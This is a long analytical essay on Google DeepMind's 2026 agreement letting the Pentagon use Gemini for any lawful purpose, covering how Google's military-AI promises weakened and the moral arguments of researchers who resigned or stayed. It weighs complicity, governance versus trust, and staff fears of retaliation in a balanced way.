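The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the same corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven's software, which did far worse in snow. Those figures are old, and the software has probably improved a lot. They also measure image recognition, not the work a language model would do. The public argument that AI has already reduced civilian deaths still rests mainly on what the systems are designed to do. Testing it would require comparing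 similar strikes with and without AI, including how often each kind killed the wrong people.

*Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI could improve humanitarian outcomes if armed forces constrain it properly, but could otherwise help them commit violations faster than anyone can oversee. It calls for legal checks throughout a system's life, from design onwards, rather than a single human approval at the end.

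Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, argues more broadly in the Bulletin that responsible investment in military technology deters unnecessary wars. If he is right, a faster kill chain might save lives without ever being used. Liguori instead expects cheaper and quicker force to be used more often. Deterrence is hard to test because nobody can count the wars that did not happen, and the experiments on automation bias have no bearing on it.

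If software cuts the preparation of a target file from four hours to one, commanders can use the other three hours to look for civilians or to prepare three more files. Either choice would comply with the 2023 directive, and a person could still approve every strike. Records of the minutes spent on each target and the proposals rejected would show which choice the Pentagon has made.

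## Google's promises on military AI and whether they bind

Google promised more than once, in different words, to keep its DeepMind researchers' work out of weapons, so the researchers did not always have to rely on the Pentagon's rules for that. The promises became weaker over time, and when Google signed the April agreement, its published rules no longer listed any forbidden uses.

| Promise | Who made it | What it covered | Who could enforce it | Status in April 2026 |
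|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of sale, 2014 | Google, to DeepMind's founders | All military and intelligence use of DeepMind's technology | The parties to the contract | No longer in effect |
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | DeepMind, its founders and thousands of other people | Lethal autonomous weapons | Nobody | Not publicly renounced |
| AI Principles, June 2018 | Google | Weapons, some surveillance, breaches of international law | Google | Replaced |
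| AI Principles, February 2025 | Google | No listed exclusions, but benefits must outweigh risks | Google | In effect |

### The condition attached to the 2014 sale

DeepMind's founders sold the company on the condition that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". The wording is Hassabis's, as Turner quotes it, and the contract is not public. Taken literally, the condition covered far more than weapons. It would have ruled out using DeepMind's models to translate intercepted messages, and probably to defend military computers against hackers.

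A condition in a contract is stronger than a public statement because a court can enforce it, but normally only the parties to the contract can ask a court to do so. After the sale, Google owned DeepMind and employed Hassabis, so he would have had to sue his own employer to enforce the condition. The founders could also have agreed to drop it, and researchers who joined later would have had no say.

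TIME reports that the protection quietly disappeared after several corporate restructurings. It is unclear when this happened or whether the founders formally consented. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and the combined laboratory built Gemini. Even if the clause had survived until then, lawyers could have disputed whether Gemini "came out of DeepMind".

Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, reminded Hassabis of the contract and said that Google now sold DeepMind's technology to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. Hassabis disputed neither point, but denied that he had compromised to get the chance to build the technology he wanted.

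### The 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons

In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, invited AI researchers and companies to sign a pledge not to take part in work on lethal autonomous weapons or "support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. According to Turner, 5,218 people signed, including all of DeepMind's founders and Jeff Dean. DeepMind also signed as an organisation.

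The signers argued that machines should not make decisions to kill for which nobody would be culpable, and that weapons making such decisions would be dangerously destabilising. They called on governments to pass laws, and said they were holding themselves to a high standard because those laws did not yet exist. No treaty or US statute has followed, so their reason for pledging still applies.

The pledge has no enforcement procedure. A signer who breaks it risks embarrassment, and a laboratory that does so may find it harder to recruit. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that recruitment will slowly become harder for DeepMind.

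Whether the April agreement breaks the pledge depends on the word "support", which the pledge does not define. Turner argues that Google is providing support by trying to build the world's best AI and supply it to armed forces that want autonomous weapons, after signing away its ability to restrict how they use it. He expects the reply that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it, and answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility".

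The reply is stronger than Turner allows, since a battery manufacturer does not support every device its customers build. But Google knew it was being asked to leave open the use of Gemini in autonomous weapons, because Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon business over that use. Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust filters that might block it. If the Pentagon put Gemini into an autonomous weapon, DeepMind could hardly claim to have kept the pledge. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has done so.

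Turner thinks a signer who stayed at Google had three honest options: explain publicly how staying was consistent with the pledge, say they no longer held it, or resign. Hassabis has come closest to the first. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he repeated that he did not think lethal autonomous weapons should exist, but added that some countries were building them and "that's just a reality". He said this 14 months before the April agreement, so he was not explaining how he reconciles that agreement with the pledge.

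### The AI Principles of 2018

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, after the staff protest over Project Maven. In *AI at Google: our principles*, Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, followed by four kinds of application that it would not "design or deploy":

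- technology likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

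Google's promise still allowed military work. The company said it would continue to help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The promise was already much narrower than the 2014 condition, although it applied to the whole company.

Fortune covered the announcement the same day under the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018), and some of the wording was vague. Google ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", but governments spy on one another constantly and have never agreed on detailed norms for it. It also ruled out technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, but a general-purpose model has no principal purpose.

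Still, Turner credits the list with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later in 2018. But Google had written the list, decided what it meant, and could change it without anyone's permission. A later edition of Google's *AI Principles* added below the four exclusions that "this list may evolve".

### What Google changed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. The new text has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It no longer lists applications that Google would not pursue.

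| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | None that violates accepted norms | Not mentioned, though Google promises to promote privacy |
| International law | No technology whose purpose contravenes it | One of several things that oversight should "align with" |
| Benefits and risks | Benefits must "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Benefits must "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |
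| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Uses by customers | Google will work to limit harmful or abusive applications | Safeguards to "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |

The test of benefits against risks hardly changed between 2018 and 2025, but in 2018 a project also had to stay off a list of banned uses. If Google's reviewers concluded that software for aiming artillery would save many more lives than it took, they could approve it under the 2025 text but would have had to reject it under the 2018 text. The bans on weapons and surveillance made a difference only in cases like this, because the test would have stopped other banned projects anyway.

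Google also weakened its commitment on international law. Under the 2018 commitment, a purpose that violated international law was a reason to refuse a project. Google's current *AI Principles* mention international law and human rights in a sentence about oversight, alongside "user goals" and "social responsibility". If the user is the Pentagon, the user's goals are military, and Google does not say which of these considerations prevails when they conflict.

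Google also dropped a set of questions in the 2018 text about technologies with many uses, which drew less attention. It had said it would consider how easily a technology could be adapted to harmful use, whether others already offered something similar, how large the effects would be, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or a custom product. These questions suit Gemini better than the ban on weapons does. Some of the answers would have favoured the April agreement, since Gemini is a general tool and has competitors.

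Hassabis attributed the change to a more dangerous world and to the spread of capable AI models. In an interview that Turner quotes, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, said he was "very disappointed". He speculated that Google feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, but said he had no inside information.

The 2025 text was still in effect after the April agreement. On 24 September 2026, ConductAtlas' *Google AI Principles*, a page that tracks changes to company policies, recorded both the clause on benefits and risks and the reference to international law.

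### Whether the April agreement breaks the principles

The 2014 condition would have ruled out the April agreement entirely, but it had lapsed. The AI Principles require more interpretation.

Google's lawyers could have defended the agreement even under the 2018 list, because Gemini is not a weapon and nobody designed it to injure people. But the list also covered technology whose "implementation" directly facilitates injury, which seems to describe a model connected to software that ranks targets for air strikes. Google might answer that the Pentagon connected the model, and that the list restricted only what Google would "design or deploy". That answer is less convincing if Google installs the servers and helps adjust the filters.

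The agreement conflicts more directly with other commitments from 2018. Google had said it would work to limit harmful or abusive applications, and would monitor its technology after deployment in appropriate cases. It then accepted a contract that covers a network it probably cannot monitor, and whose only reported limits on weapons and surveillance begin with "should not". The agreement therefore contradicted the aims of the 2018 text from the day Google signed it, and would probably have violated its wording once the Pentagon used Gemini for targeting.

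The current text contains no ban, so Google has to show only that the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Turner objects that Google cannot weigh the benefits and risks of uses it never hears about. Google could perhaps weigh the agreement as a whole, as an insurer prices a thousand policies without knowing which houses will burn. But it would need a reasonable estimate of how the Pentagon would use Gemini, and the contract does not require the Pentagon to provide one.

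But when Hassabis and Manyika announced the principles, they wrote that Google would be "always evaluating specific work" for its benefits and risks (quoted in Common Dreams, 2025). The agreement permits every lawful use rather than specific work, so it fits the principles better than it fits the two leaders' explanation of them.

A clearer breach could arise over international law. The agreement relies on the US government's view of what is lawful, while the principles refer to "widely accepted principles of international law". These standards usually agree, but they can differ, as they did when the Pentagon defended boat strikes that independent experts thought might be war crimes. If Gemini helped to plan such a strike, Google's technology would be supporting an operation that conflicted with the company's principles, and Google might never find out.

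On the public evidence, signing the agreement probably did not break Google's current principles, mainly because they forbid so little. Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against them, but it has not published a review of this one. Common Dreams reported that when the agreement became public, a Google spokesperson said the company was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. The spokesperson was defending Google by pointing to other companies, without addressing Google's own rules.

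### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

Hassabis defended the 2025 text ten days after the change, telling Axios that "our values and our intent" had not changed and that "we're the same people who we were yesterday". In April he went further, telling Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said their fundamental point had always been to weigh benefits against harms, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

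Turner replies that Hassabis had announced the removal of the bans on weapons and surveillance, so the two statements cannot both be true. He raised the contradiction in an internal discussion channel on his last day, and says many colleagues expressed disappointment. Mowshowitz also rejects Hassabis's claim. He would have accepted an admission that Pichai had overruled Hassabis, but not a denial that anything had happened.

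Hassabis's statement to Perrigo misdescribes the text of the principles. Google removed two explicit bans, and Google (2026) wrote in a progress report that it had "updated" the principles the year before. Hassabis was right that the weighing test dates from 2018. His earlier remark to Axios is easier to defend because it was about people's intentions, but outsiders can't check it for the same reason.

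Turner also disputes that a weighing test is a principle. To him, a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. A company that decides case by case whether to build a weapon will face pressure from a customer with a large budget, a sales team that wants the contract, and perhaps a government making threats. A fixed rule lets it decide before that pressure begins. Staff can also check whether the company has followed a fixed rule, which they cannot do with a private judgement about benefits.

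Hassabis told his biographer that it was "not realistic" to set bright-line rules years in advance, because whoever wrote them would probably put the lines in the wrong places. The 2018 list, for example, banned weapons without distinguishing air defence from attack, and even Turner's own draft standards needed an exemption for missile defence. A rule written in 2018 also gave little guidance on a model like Gemini, which did not yet exist.

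Even if the ban on weapons was outdated, Google could have replaced it with a narrower one, such as a ban on weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. Hassabis says he opposes such weapons, so that ban would not have conflicted with his stated views. Google instead removed the whole list, and fourteen months later the company had no published rule to point to when the Pentagon asked to use Google's AI for any lawful purpose.

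### DeepMind's attempt at independence

DeepMind's founders also wanted an independent ethics board, which was reportedly a condition of the 2014 sale, according to a chronology by Kirsch that Mowshowitz quotes. Kirsch writes that the board met once, informally, in 2015 and was then "effectively abandoned".

Hassabis also tried to move DeepMind into a separate legal structure under a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. According to Turner, the move was meant to keep Google's need for profit from determining how DeepMind used artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) if DeepMind managed to build it.

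Such a board might have been able to stop Google from putting DeepMind's models on classified networks, depending on its powers, which the two sides never settled. Its position would still have been weak because, as Perrigo points out, only a few companies have the enormous computing power needed to build this kind of AI, which gives Google leverage over Hassabis. Whatever its legal form, a laboratory that needs Google's computers to train its next model is not fully independent of Google.

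Hassabis later told his biographer that in the talks with Google he had wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's goodwill. He came to think this was very hard to achieve, and said a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". So he decided to put the same energy into building trust with Google's leaders. He would then be included in discussions when a safety issue came up, and have a record of shared successes that would make people listen. He described the change as growing up from an idealist into a realist.

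Turner notes that Hassabis reached this view only after Pichai had turned him down. The timing is a reason for suspicion, but it does not make the view wrong, since people often learn from failed negotiations.

### Kirsch's case against relying on trust

Kirsch's essay *Trust is not Governance* argues against this reliance on trust. He also made the same argument in a short series of posts, which Mowshowitz quotes. Some steps in the argument are stronger than others.

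Kirsch starts from DeepMind's record, which began with an ethics board that barely met, followed by exclusions for weapons and surveillance that Google dropped after seven years, and then a Pentagon contract. Anyone can confirm the change to the exclusions by comparing the two texts. The history of the ethics board is less certain, and Hassabis could cite the board himself as a formal structure that achieved nothing. Kirsch's best answer would be that the board never governed anything, since it met only once, informally.

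Kirsch argues that Hassabis deliberately chose trust over governance, and quotes his remark that "safety isn't about governance structures". The quotation is accurate, but Hassabis was talking about the safety of a technology with unknown consequences, not arms contracts. Kirsch's wider reading is still reasonable, because the founders had sought the ban on military use and the ethics board in the same sale, and Hassabis offers no other account of how DeepMind would limit what Google does with its work.

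Kirsch then calls the Pentagon contract the "litmus test" of Hassabis's bet. Trust between colleagues is easy to maintain while nothing important depends on it, but in April Google faced commercial and political pressure and signed a contract with no veto and no clearly binding limits. Turner makes the same argument and calls the terms close to the worst he had thought possible. He concedes that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse. Outsiders cannot rule this out because they do not know what Hassabis argued for in private. Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest might show that internal influence worked, but there is no public evidence that Hassabis had a part in it.

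The conclusion that DeepMind needed governance also depends on the assumption, unstated in Kirsch's posts, that a formal structure would have done better under the same pressure. This assumption is the weakest part of the case, because a board would have read the same news about Anthropic's punishment and might also have given in. Anthropic's refusal does not settle whether a formal structure would have helped, because the company had both written bans in its contract and a chief executive willing to lose the business over them. Turner sees Anthropic as an exception and concludes that society cannot rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm.

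Turner gives a better reason to prefer a formal structure. He grants that a board may fail in a crisis, but says an executive faces the same crisis with worse incentives, including shares in the company, friendships with colleagues and a self-image tied to the job. The executive also decides in private, whereas a formal rule at least makes a retreat visible. When Google dropped its list in 2025, employees and journalists could see exactly what had been removed. But if Google's leaders now give less weight to the risk of harm than they did in 2018, outsiders can't tell from the published text.

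Hassabis accepts outside governance for some purposes. In July 2026 he proposed a US standards body for the most advanced AI models, similar to FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the dangers became serious enough. Mowshowitz thought the proposal was a good start but insufficient. As described, the body would examine what a model can do before release, so it would not address Kirsch's complaint that Google cannot control what the Pentagon does with Gemini afterwards.

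Personal trust also depends on who holds the job, whereas a written charter would have applied to both Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis stopped running the laboratory day to day in August, and Kavukcuoglu has since had to build his own standing with Google's leaders, though Hassabis may still have a say.

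## The moral case for leaving and the case for supplying the military

Google gave its researchers a reason to distrust it when it weakened its promises, but people can distrust their employer and still think their own work is harmless. The four who left also seem to have believed that staying would make them partly responsible for what Google's customers did.

None of them set this out as a formal argument. Put together, their statements support something like this:

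1. The Pentagon will probably use Gemini in operations that kill people, and some of those operations will be wrong.
2. People who improve Gemini contribute to those operations.
3. Under the April agreement, they can neither find out about wrongful uses nor prevent them.
4. Nobody should knowingly contribute to probable serious wrongs on such terms.
5. So they should leave Google.

Liguori's main objection was to working for a company that would help kill people, so the wording of the contract mattered less to her. Kirsch objected mainly that Google could neither see nor veto what the Pentagon did. Turner shared that concern, and had also warned colleagues that the Pentagon's idea of a lawful operation might include war crimes. Mayrhofer made a similar point about the US government and international law, but he worked on Android rather than Gemini.

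A DeepMind researcher who had not resigned told Nolan, "The things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways." The researcher said this might include uses without enough oversight and uses that harm people.

The conclusion goes further than the steps before it, which show at most that researchers should stop improving Gemini. Some could do that by moving to another team. Liguori was already on DeepMind's Impact Accelerator, a team that looks for socially useful applications of AI. She now calls her work there "building the nice face of the devil", according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). She felt hypocritical discussing good causes while nobody mentioned Project Nimbus. If a project that saves electricity also makes Google look respectable, moving to it does not end a person's contribution. Mayrhofer drew a narrower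 line, working out his notice but not on AI that the agreement might cover.

### Complicity

A person is complicit, in the usual philosophical sense, when they knowingly contribute to a wrong that someone else commits. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin analysed the idea in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Their account of how much blame a contributor deserves comes down to a rough formula:

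blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily and on what they knew or should have known. A person can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, but if their act could not have contributed anything, the first part of the formula is zero.

A typical Gemini researcher does not share the purpose of anyone who commits a war crime, and makes only a tiny contribution to any one strike because thousands of people build the model. But the wrong could be very serious, and Gemini could contribute to many operations. The researcher also knows the reported terms of the contract, though not what the Pentagon does under it.

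Turner's remark that a blindfold does not absolve responsibility is about this kind of ignorance. It applies best to Google's leaders, who accepted terms that would keep them from knowing. Most researchers had no say in the terms and learned of them from the news. Those who stayed after that knew what Google had agreed to, so the remark partly applies to them too.

Lepora and Goodin also argue that complicity can be justified when it prevents something worse. That makes the fourth step too strict as an absolute rule. It is more plausible as a strong reason to stop that other reasons could outweigh.

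### Whether the Pentagon will use Gemini to kill wrongly

Employees who oppose the agreement cannot point to a known case of Gemini helping to kill anyone. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said that models like Gemini were too slow and too large to run inside something like a drone. The Pentagon has also said it will not use AI for fully autonomous weapons or large-scale domestic spying, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*.

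That assurance is hard to rely on. Turner notes that in 2026 the Pentagon asked for more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marine Corps. A model too large to fit inside a drone can still contribute to a death. Claude reportedly helped to propose targets in Iran, under a stricter contract than Google's. The researcher who spoke to Nolan worried most that if companies hand over today's models with few limits, they will find it harder to impose limits on more capable ones.

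Gemini will therefore probably contribute to lethal operations, if it has not already. The employees who left disagree about whether those operations will be wrong. For someone who opposes all offensive war, helping with any attack is reason enough to leave, but someone who thinks attacks can be justified needs evidence that this government will kill unjustly. Turner cited the boat strikes off Venezuela, which he said had killed 215 people by 28 June. No public evidence shows that Gemini was involved in them, but their legality is disputed, so the Pentagon's judgment of what is lawful does not settle the moral question.

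### A general-purpose model is many steps from a strike

A researcher who makes Gemini better at reading long documents is many steps removed from a missile that hits a house. Google's sales staff, the engineers who install the servers, the Pentagon's programmers, intelligence analysts, lawyers and a commander all make decisions in between that the researcher cannot foresee. If every distant contributor were seriously to blame, the people who grow the army's food would be too.

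Maps are a useful comparison. A company that sells good maps to everyone will sell some to armies, which will use them to plan attacks. Few people think its cartographers should resign, even though a map can contribute directly to a disaster. In May 1999, for example, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency, and US officials blamed the mistake partly on maps that did not show the embassy's new location.

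Gemini's makers are closer to the result than a mapmaker is, because the model can recommend whether to attack a building as well as show an officer where it is. Its mistakes are also harder to predict than a map's, which an officer can check against a recent photograph, and they often sound convincing. In the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*, an unnamed researcher said Google's technical experts were especially worried because they knew the models' limitations. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said Google had not trained or evaluated its general-purpose models specifically for such uses.

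Google has also reportedly promised to adjust Gemini's safety filters when the government asks. Like a mapmaker who redraws maps at an army's request, it would then be doing more than selling a product. An engineer who adjusts the filters for the Pentagon contributes more directly to the military's work than a colleague who improves Gemini's French, and so has a stronger reason to refuse.

### "Someone else would do it"

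Google can replace a researcher who leaves, and the Pentagon can use models from OpenAI or xAI if Google refuses. Nolan points out that Google can also argue that other companies have accepted such terms. A researcher who resigns might therefore lose a career without sparing anyone from harm in a war.

Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, the job will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Taking the job seems right if only the results matter. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the special responsibility each person has for their own actions, so George's refusal can make sense even if the weapons still get made.

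But the case also suggests that leaving can do harm. If George would have slowed the research, keeping his conscience clean might harm other people. An equally capable replacement for Turner might care less about military misuse. If nobody took over his alignment work, Gemini might become a little less safe for everyone, including people near a battlefield. The people who resign over AI safety or military ethics are likely to be those whose caution a laboratory most needs.

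The claim that someone else would do the work is also less certain than it sounds. A researcher like Dean is much harder to replace than an ordinary engineer. The effect of one refusal can also depend on whether other companies refuse. Turner thinks a second large company defying the administration, after Anthropic, would have encouraged the rest of the industry to be more independent.

Even if the Pentagon did not need another model, it also gained from Google's signature because each company that signed made Anthropic look more isolated. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, called the agreements with the large technology companies a "counterstatement" to the Anthropic dispute and presented them as the companies' declaration of support for all lawful uses.

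The excuse does succeed in some cases. A researcher whose resignation would change nothing cannot claim that leaving will save lives, but can still say that they do not want to take part, as Williams's chemist could. Liguori's reasons are mostly of this kind. Turner's campaign aimed at results, and he resigned only after it had failed.

### Soldiers and commanders bear the responsibility

One argument for supplying the military is that the researchers are claiming a responsibility that belongs to others. The law of war places duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, and a commander who approves an unlawful strike cannot blame a software company. Armed forces could hardly function if every supplier had to investigate every operation, and suppliers in a democracy usually have good reason to trust the legal system to do that.

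But a commander's responsibility does not rule out other people's. If a man lends a car to a friend who he knows is planning a robbery, the friend is fully responsible for the robbery, and the man is still responsible for lending the car. Turner similarly blames Trump, Hegseth, Pichai and Dean for the April agreement, though not equally. He directs most of his criticism at people with stated ethical commitments, because he thought he might persuade them and had no hope of persuading Hegseth.

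A supplier has more reason to trust the legal system when courts and legislators can discover abuses, and they can discover much less on a classified network. A researcher therefore has less reason to assume that someone else will catch a wrongful use, although this does not mean that companies should overrule governments.

The Nimbus contract raises the same difficulty outside the United States. Breese reports that its terms bar Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. An employee who learned of an abuse under the contract might be unable to get Google to act on it, even without the secrecy of a classified network.

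### Staying may prevent something worse

Hassabis chose to stay close to Google's leaders and influence them from within. An ordinary researcher can make a more modest version of his argument. Employees can sign letters, raise problems with managers and refuse particular tasks, but they lose their access if they leave.

Turner replied, "What steering?" He thought the April agreement might be the clearest red line the Gemini project would ever face, yet the employees' influence had not produced a single binding limit. He also argued that staying can reduce a person's influence. If people who have pledged not to support autonomous weapons remain after their employer signs such a contract, managers and governments learn that they don't have to take the next pledge seriously. Turner believed a pledge has to bind even when keeping it requires personal sacrifice.

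His evidence is strong for this contract but weaker for everything else the company does, because outsiders see the contracts that Google signs but few of those it turns down. Google withdrew from the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review, which needed people inside the company to conduct it. Employees may also have stopped projects that never became public.

Lepora and Goodin examine a much harder case of the same kind. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, many of the killers took control of refugee camps in Zaire and diverted aid to themselves. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other sections stayed for a time. The doctors who stayed were helping murderers keep their hold on the camps, but they could count the patients they treated. A DeepMind researcher can similarly ask whether staying gives them a real chance to protect someone. It might for a member of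 the ethics review or a safety engineer with access to decision-makers. A researcher who improves Gemini's general abilities and has no say over contracts has a much weaker case for staying.

A reader commenting on Turner's essay on the discussion site LessWrong suggested that Google could resist less openly by signing a contract and then delaying the work. The reader cited wartime Bulgaria, which by this account agreed to cooperate with Nazi Germany and then let administrative problems get in the way. Someone replied that Google had expressly given up its veto and agreed to adjust its filters, and that nobody in its leadership seemed inclined to resist. Secret obstruction would also be dangerous in military software, because a system its makers had quietly weakened could fail and harm the civilians they wanted to protect. Open refusal is safer, and it lets the Pentagon find another supplier.

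### Walker's defence of the agreement

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the agreement in a memo to staff on 28 April, the day after Google signed it. According to the Financial Times, he wrote that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments since its earliest days. He argued that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies".

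Walker gave examples of earlier classified work, including cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and healthcare for veterans. They are a fair reminder that much government work is harmless or good, and that refusing all of it would do harm, since misunderstandings between diplomats can also cause deaths. But the critics' open letter was about "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses, and Walker's examples do not explain why Google had to permit such uses in order to provide the other services.

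He repeated Google's usual statement on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and wrote that Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs". This comparison shows that Google was not unusually permissive in accepting all lawful uses, but it is a weak moral defence because every company could excuse itself by citing the others. It also leaves out Anthropic, which had refused.

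Walker's last argument was that governments everywhere already had access to open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, and were using it for national security. Google could not keep AI out of war by refusing to supply it. That is true, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that democracies need Google. If free models are good enough for the Pentagon's purposes, Gemini adds little to the defence of democracy. If Gemini is much better, supplying it makes a difference, and Google is responsible for the harmful uses as well as the good ones.

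Google could have argued that it had no choice, because it had just seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic, and Nolan reports that the company could cite significant legal and business risks in refusing. Threats usually reduce blame, since responsibility depends partly on whether a person acted freely. But the memo does not include this argument, and Google cannot easily say that it signed under duress when it calls itself proud of the agreement.

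### Hassabis on a more dangerous world

In an answer that Turner reproduces, Hassabis told Perrigo a year before the April agreement that "the world's become a much more dangerous place". He said nobody could take it for granted any longer that "democratic values are going to win out", so Google needed to work with governments. He also gave a commercial reason, saying that this also helped the company to work with regulated industries such as banking and healthcare.

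When Demis Hassabis handed over Google DeepMind's daily operations in August 2026, he wrote in a message quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) that artificial general intelligence felt "close at hand". If he is right, both his argument and his critics' become more urgent. A hostile state with such a system would be far more dangerous, and so would a government that used one without limits against its own people.

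A fuller version of his argument is that other countries' armed forces will adopt AI whatever Google does, and a democracy with worse AI might lose a war or invite one by looking weak. Only a few companies can build the best models, so if the most scrupulous ones refuse, the military will have to use less reliable software or buy from suppliers who care less about safety. People would then die because of a refusal, although nobody could know in advance who they would be. A researcher with relatives in a threatened country could find this a better reason to stay than any salary.

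The argument depends on the government using the AI to protect democracy. In their open letter, employees warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). A government could use the same model to defend democratic allies abroad and to profile critics at home. Hassabis's reasons are therefore a much stronger case for supplying the armed forces than for leaving out a binding limit on domestic surveillance, since such a limit would barely hinder soldiers at the front.

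In replying to Hassabis, Turner supposes for the sake of argument that the United States must adopt autonomous weapons or lose the world to authoritarian states. He argues that even then, giving the Pentagon whatever it demands is not necessarily the best course. Google could supply AI for the uses it considers ethical and refuse the rest, as his draft terms would have allowed.

Turner accepts, however, that the Pentagon was not offering such a contract, so in practice Google's choice in April was probably between this agreement and none. Turner would have chosen none, and the armed forces would have lost little because several other suppliers were available. Hassabis could answer that joint efforts depend on people not excusing themselves just because others are taking part. But the employees who resigned say the same about joint wrongdoing, so if he argued this, he could not dismiss their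 resignations on the ground that someone else would do the work.

Turner also suggested that Google could keep the contract and lobby Congress for legal safeguards. Even a company that had been forced to sign, he wrote, could use its enormous influence this way. Elected representatives would then set the limits, which would apply equally to Google's competitors. Since Walker told staff that AI was not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, Google would have no obvious principled reason to oppose a law against it.

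## Fear of retaliation and the law on speaking out

In October and November 2026, Google staff told reporters that they were afraid to argue publicly that the company should drop a military contract or lobby for legal limits on it. They feared the terms of their employment contracts and remembered how Google had treated earlier protesters. The law also protects people who expose wrongdoing much more than people who object to something lawful.

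### What staff say they fear

Liguori has given the fullest account under her own name. She told Breese she had always been prepared for Google to fire her over her activism, but "being sued by Google is different". Breese puts the market value of Google's parent company at about $3.5 trillion, so Google could outspend any former employee in court.

Most of the other testimony is anonymous. The Washington Post interviewed two DeepMind employees and examined one contract for an article of 3 November, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The researcher who spoke to Nolan in May also asked for anonymity. Some of these people may have spoken to more than one outlet, and nobody has published a survey, so the share of staff who are afraid is unknown. Wilkins reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the non-disparagement clause, and that some compared it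 to George Orwell's *1984*. So the concern extends beyond the few who spoke to reporters, although some participants may not have been afraid.

Other evidence suggests that open criticism does not always cost people their jobs. Turner called the April agreement "shameful" on X while he still worked at Google, and chose to leave six weeks later. Kirsch also criticised it publicly in April and stayed until October. There is no public report that Google disciplined either of them. Both were established researchers who could expect to find other work, but a junior engineer whose visa depends on the job has more to lose.

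After Liguori returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Project Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted links to news articles in internal channels. She says the company deleted any containing the word "genocide" under a policy against "aggressive language". Such a policy can help colleagues who disagree about a war work together, but here it also made the war harder to discuss. Google did not dismiss her, and she remained an employee for another year before resigning.

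"Retaliation" can mean dismissal or a stalled career. Staff also worry about two contract terms that Google could enforce in court.

| Risk | What it means | Evidence at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Google ends the person's employment | Dismissals in 2019 and 2024, for disputed reasons |
| Stalled career | Managers withhold promotions or good projects | Allegations by protest organisers in 2019, but no documented case over the April agreement |
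| Confidentiality duty | The employee may not reveal the company's private information | A usual term in the technology industry |
| Non-disparagement clause | The employee may not criticise the company, even using public information | Liguori's published contract and the one the Post examined |

A stalled career is the hardest of these forms of retaliation to prove, because a manager can nearly always find a legitimate reason to promote someone else. A dismissed employee can point to the date of the dismissal and usually to a stated reason.

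Confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses restrict different things. An engineer who publishes the text of the April agreement breaks the duty of confidentiality. An engineer who reads about the agreement in a newspaper and calls it shameful reveals no secret, but may still break a non-disparagement clause. Most of what Liguori and Kirsch have said in public is criticism that reveals no secrets.

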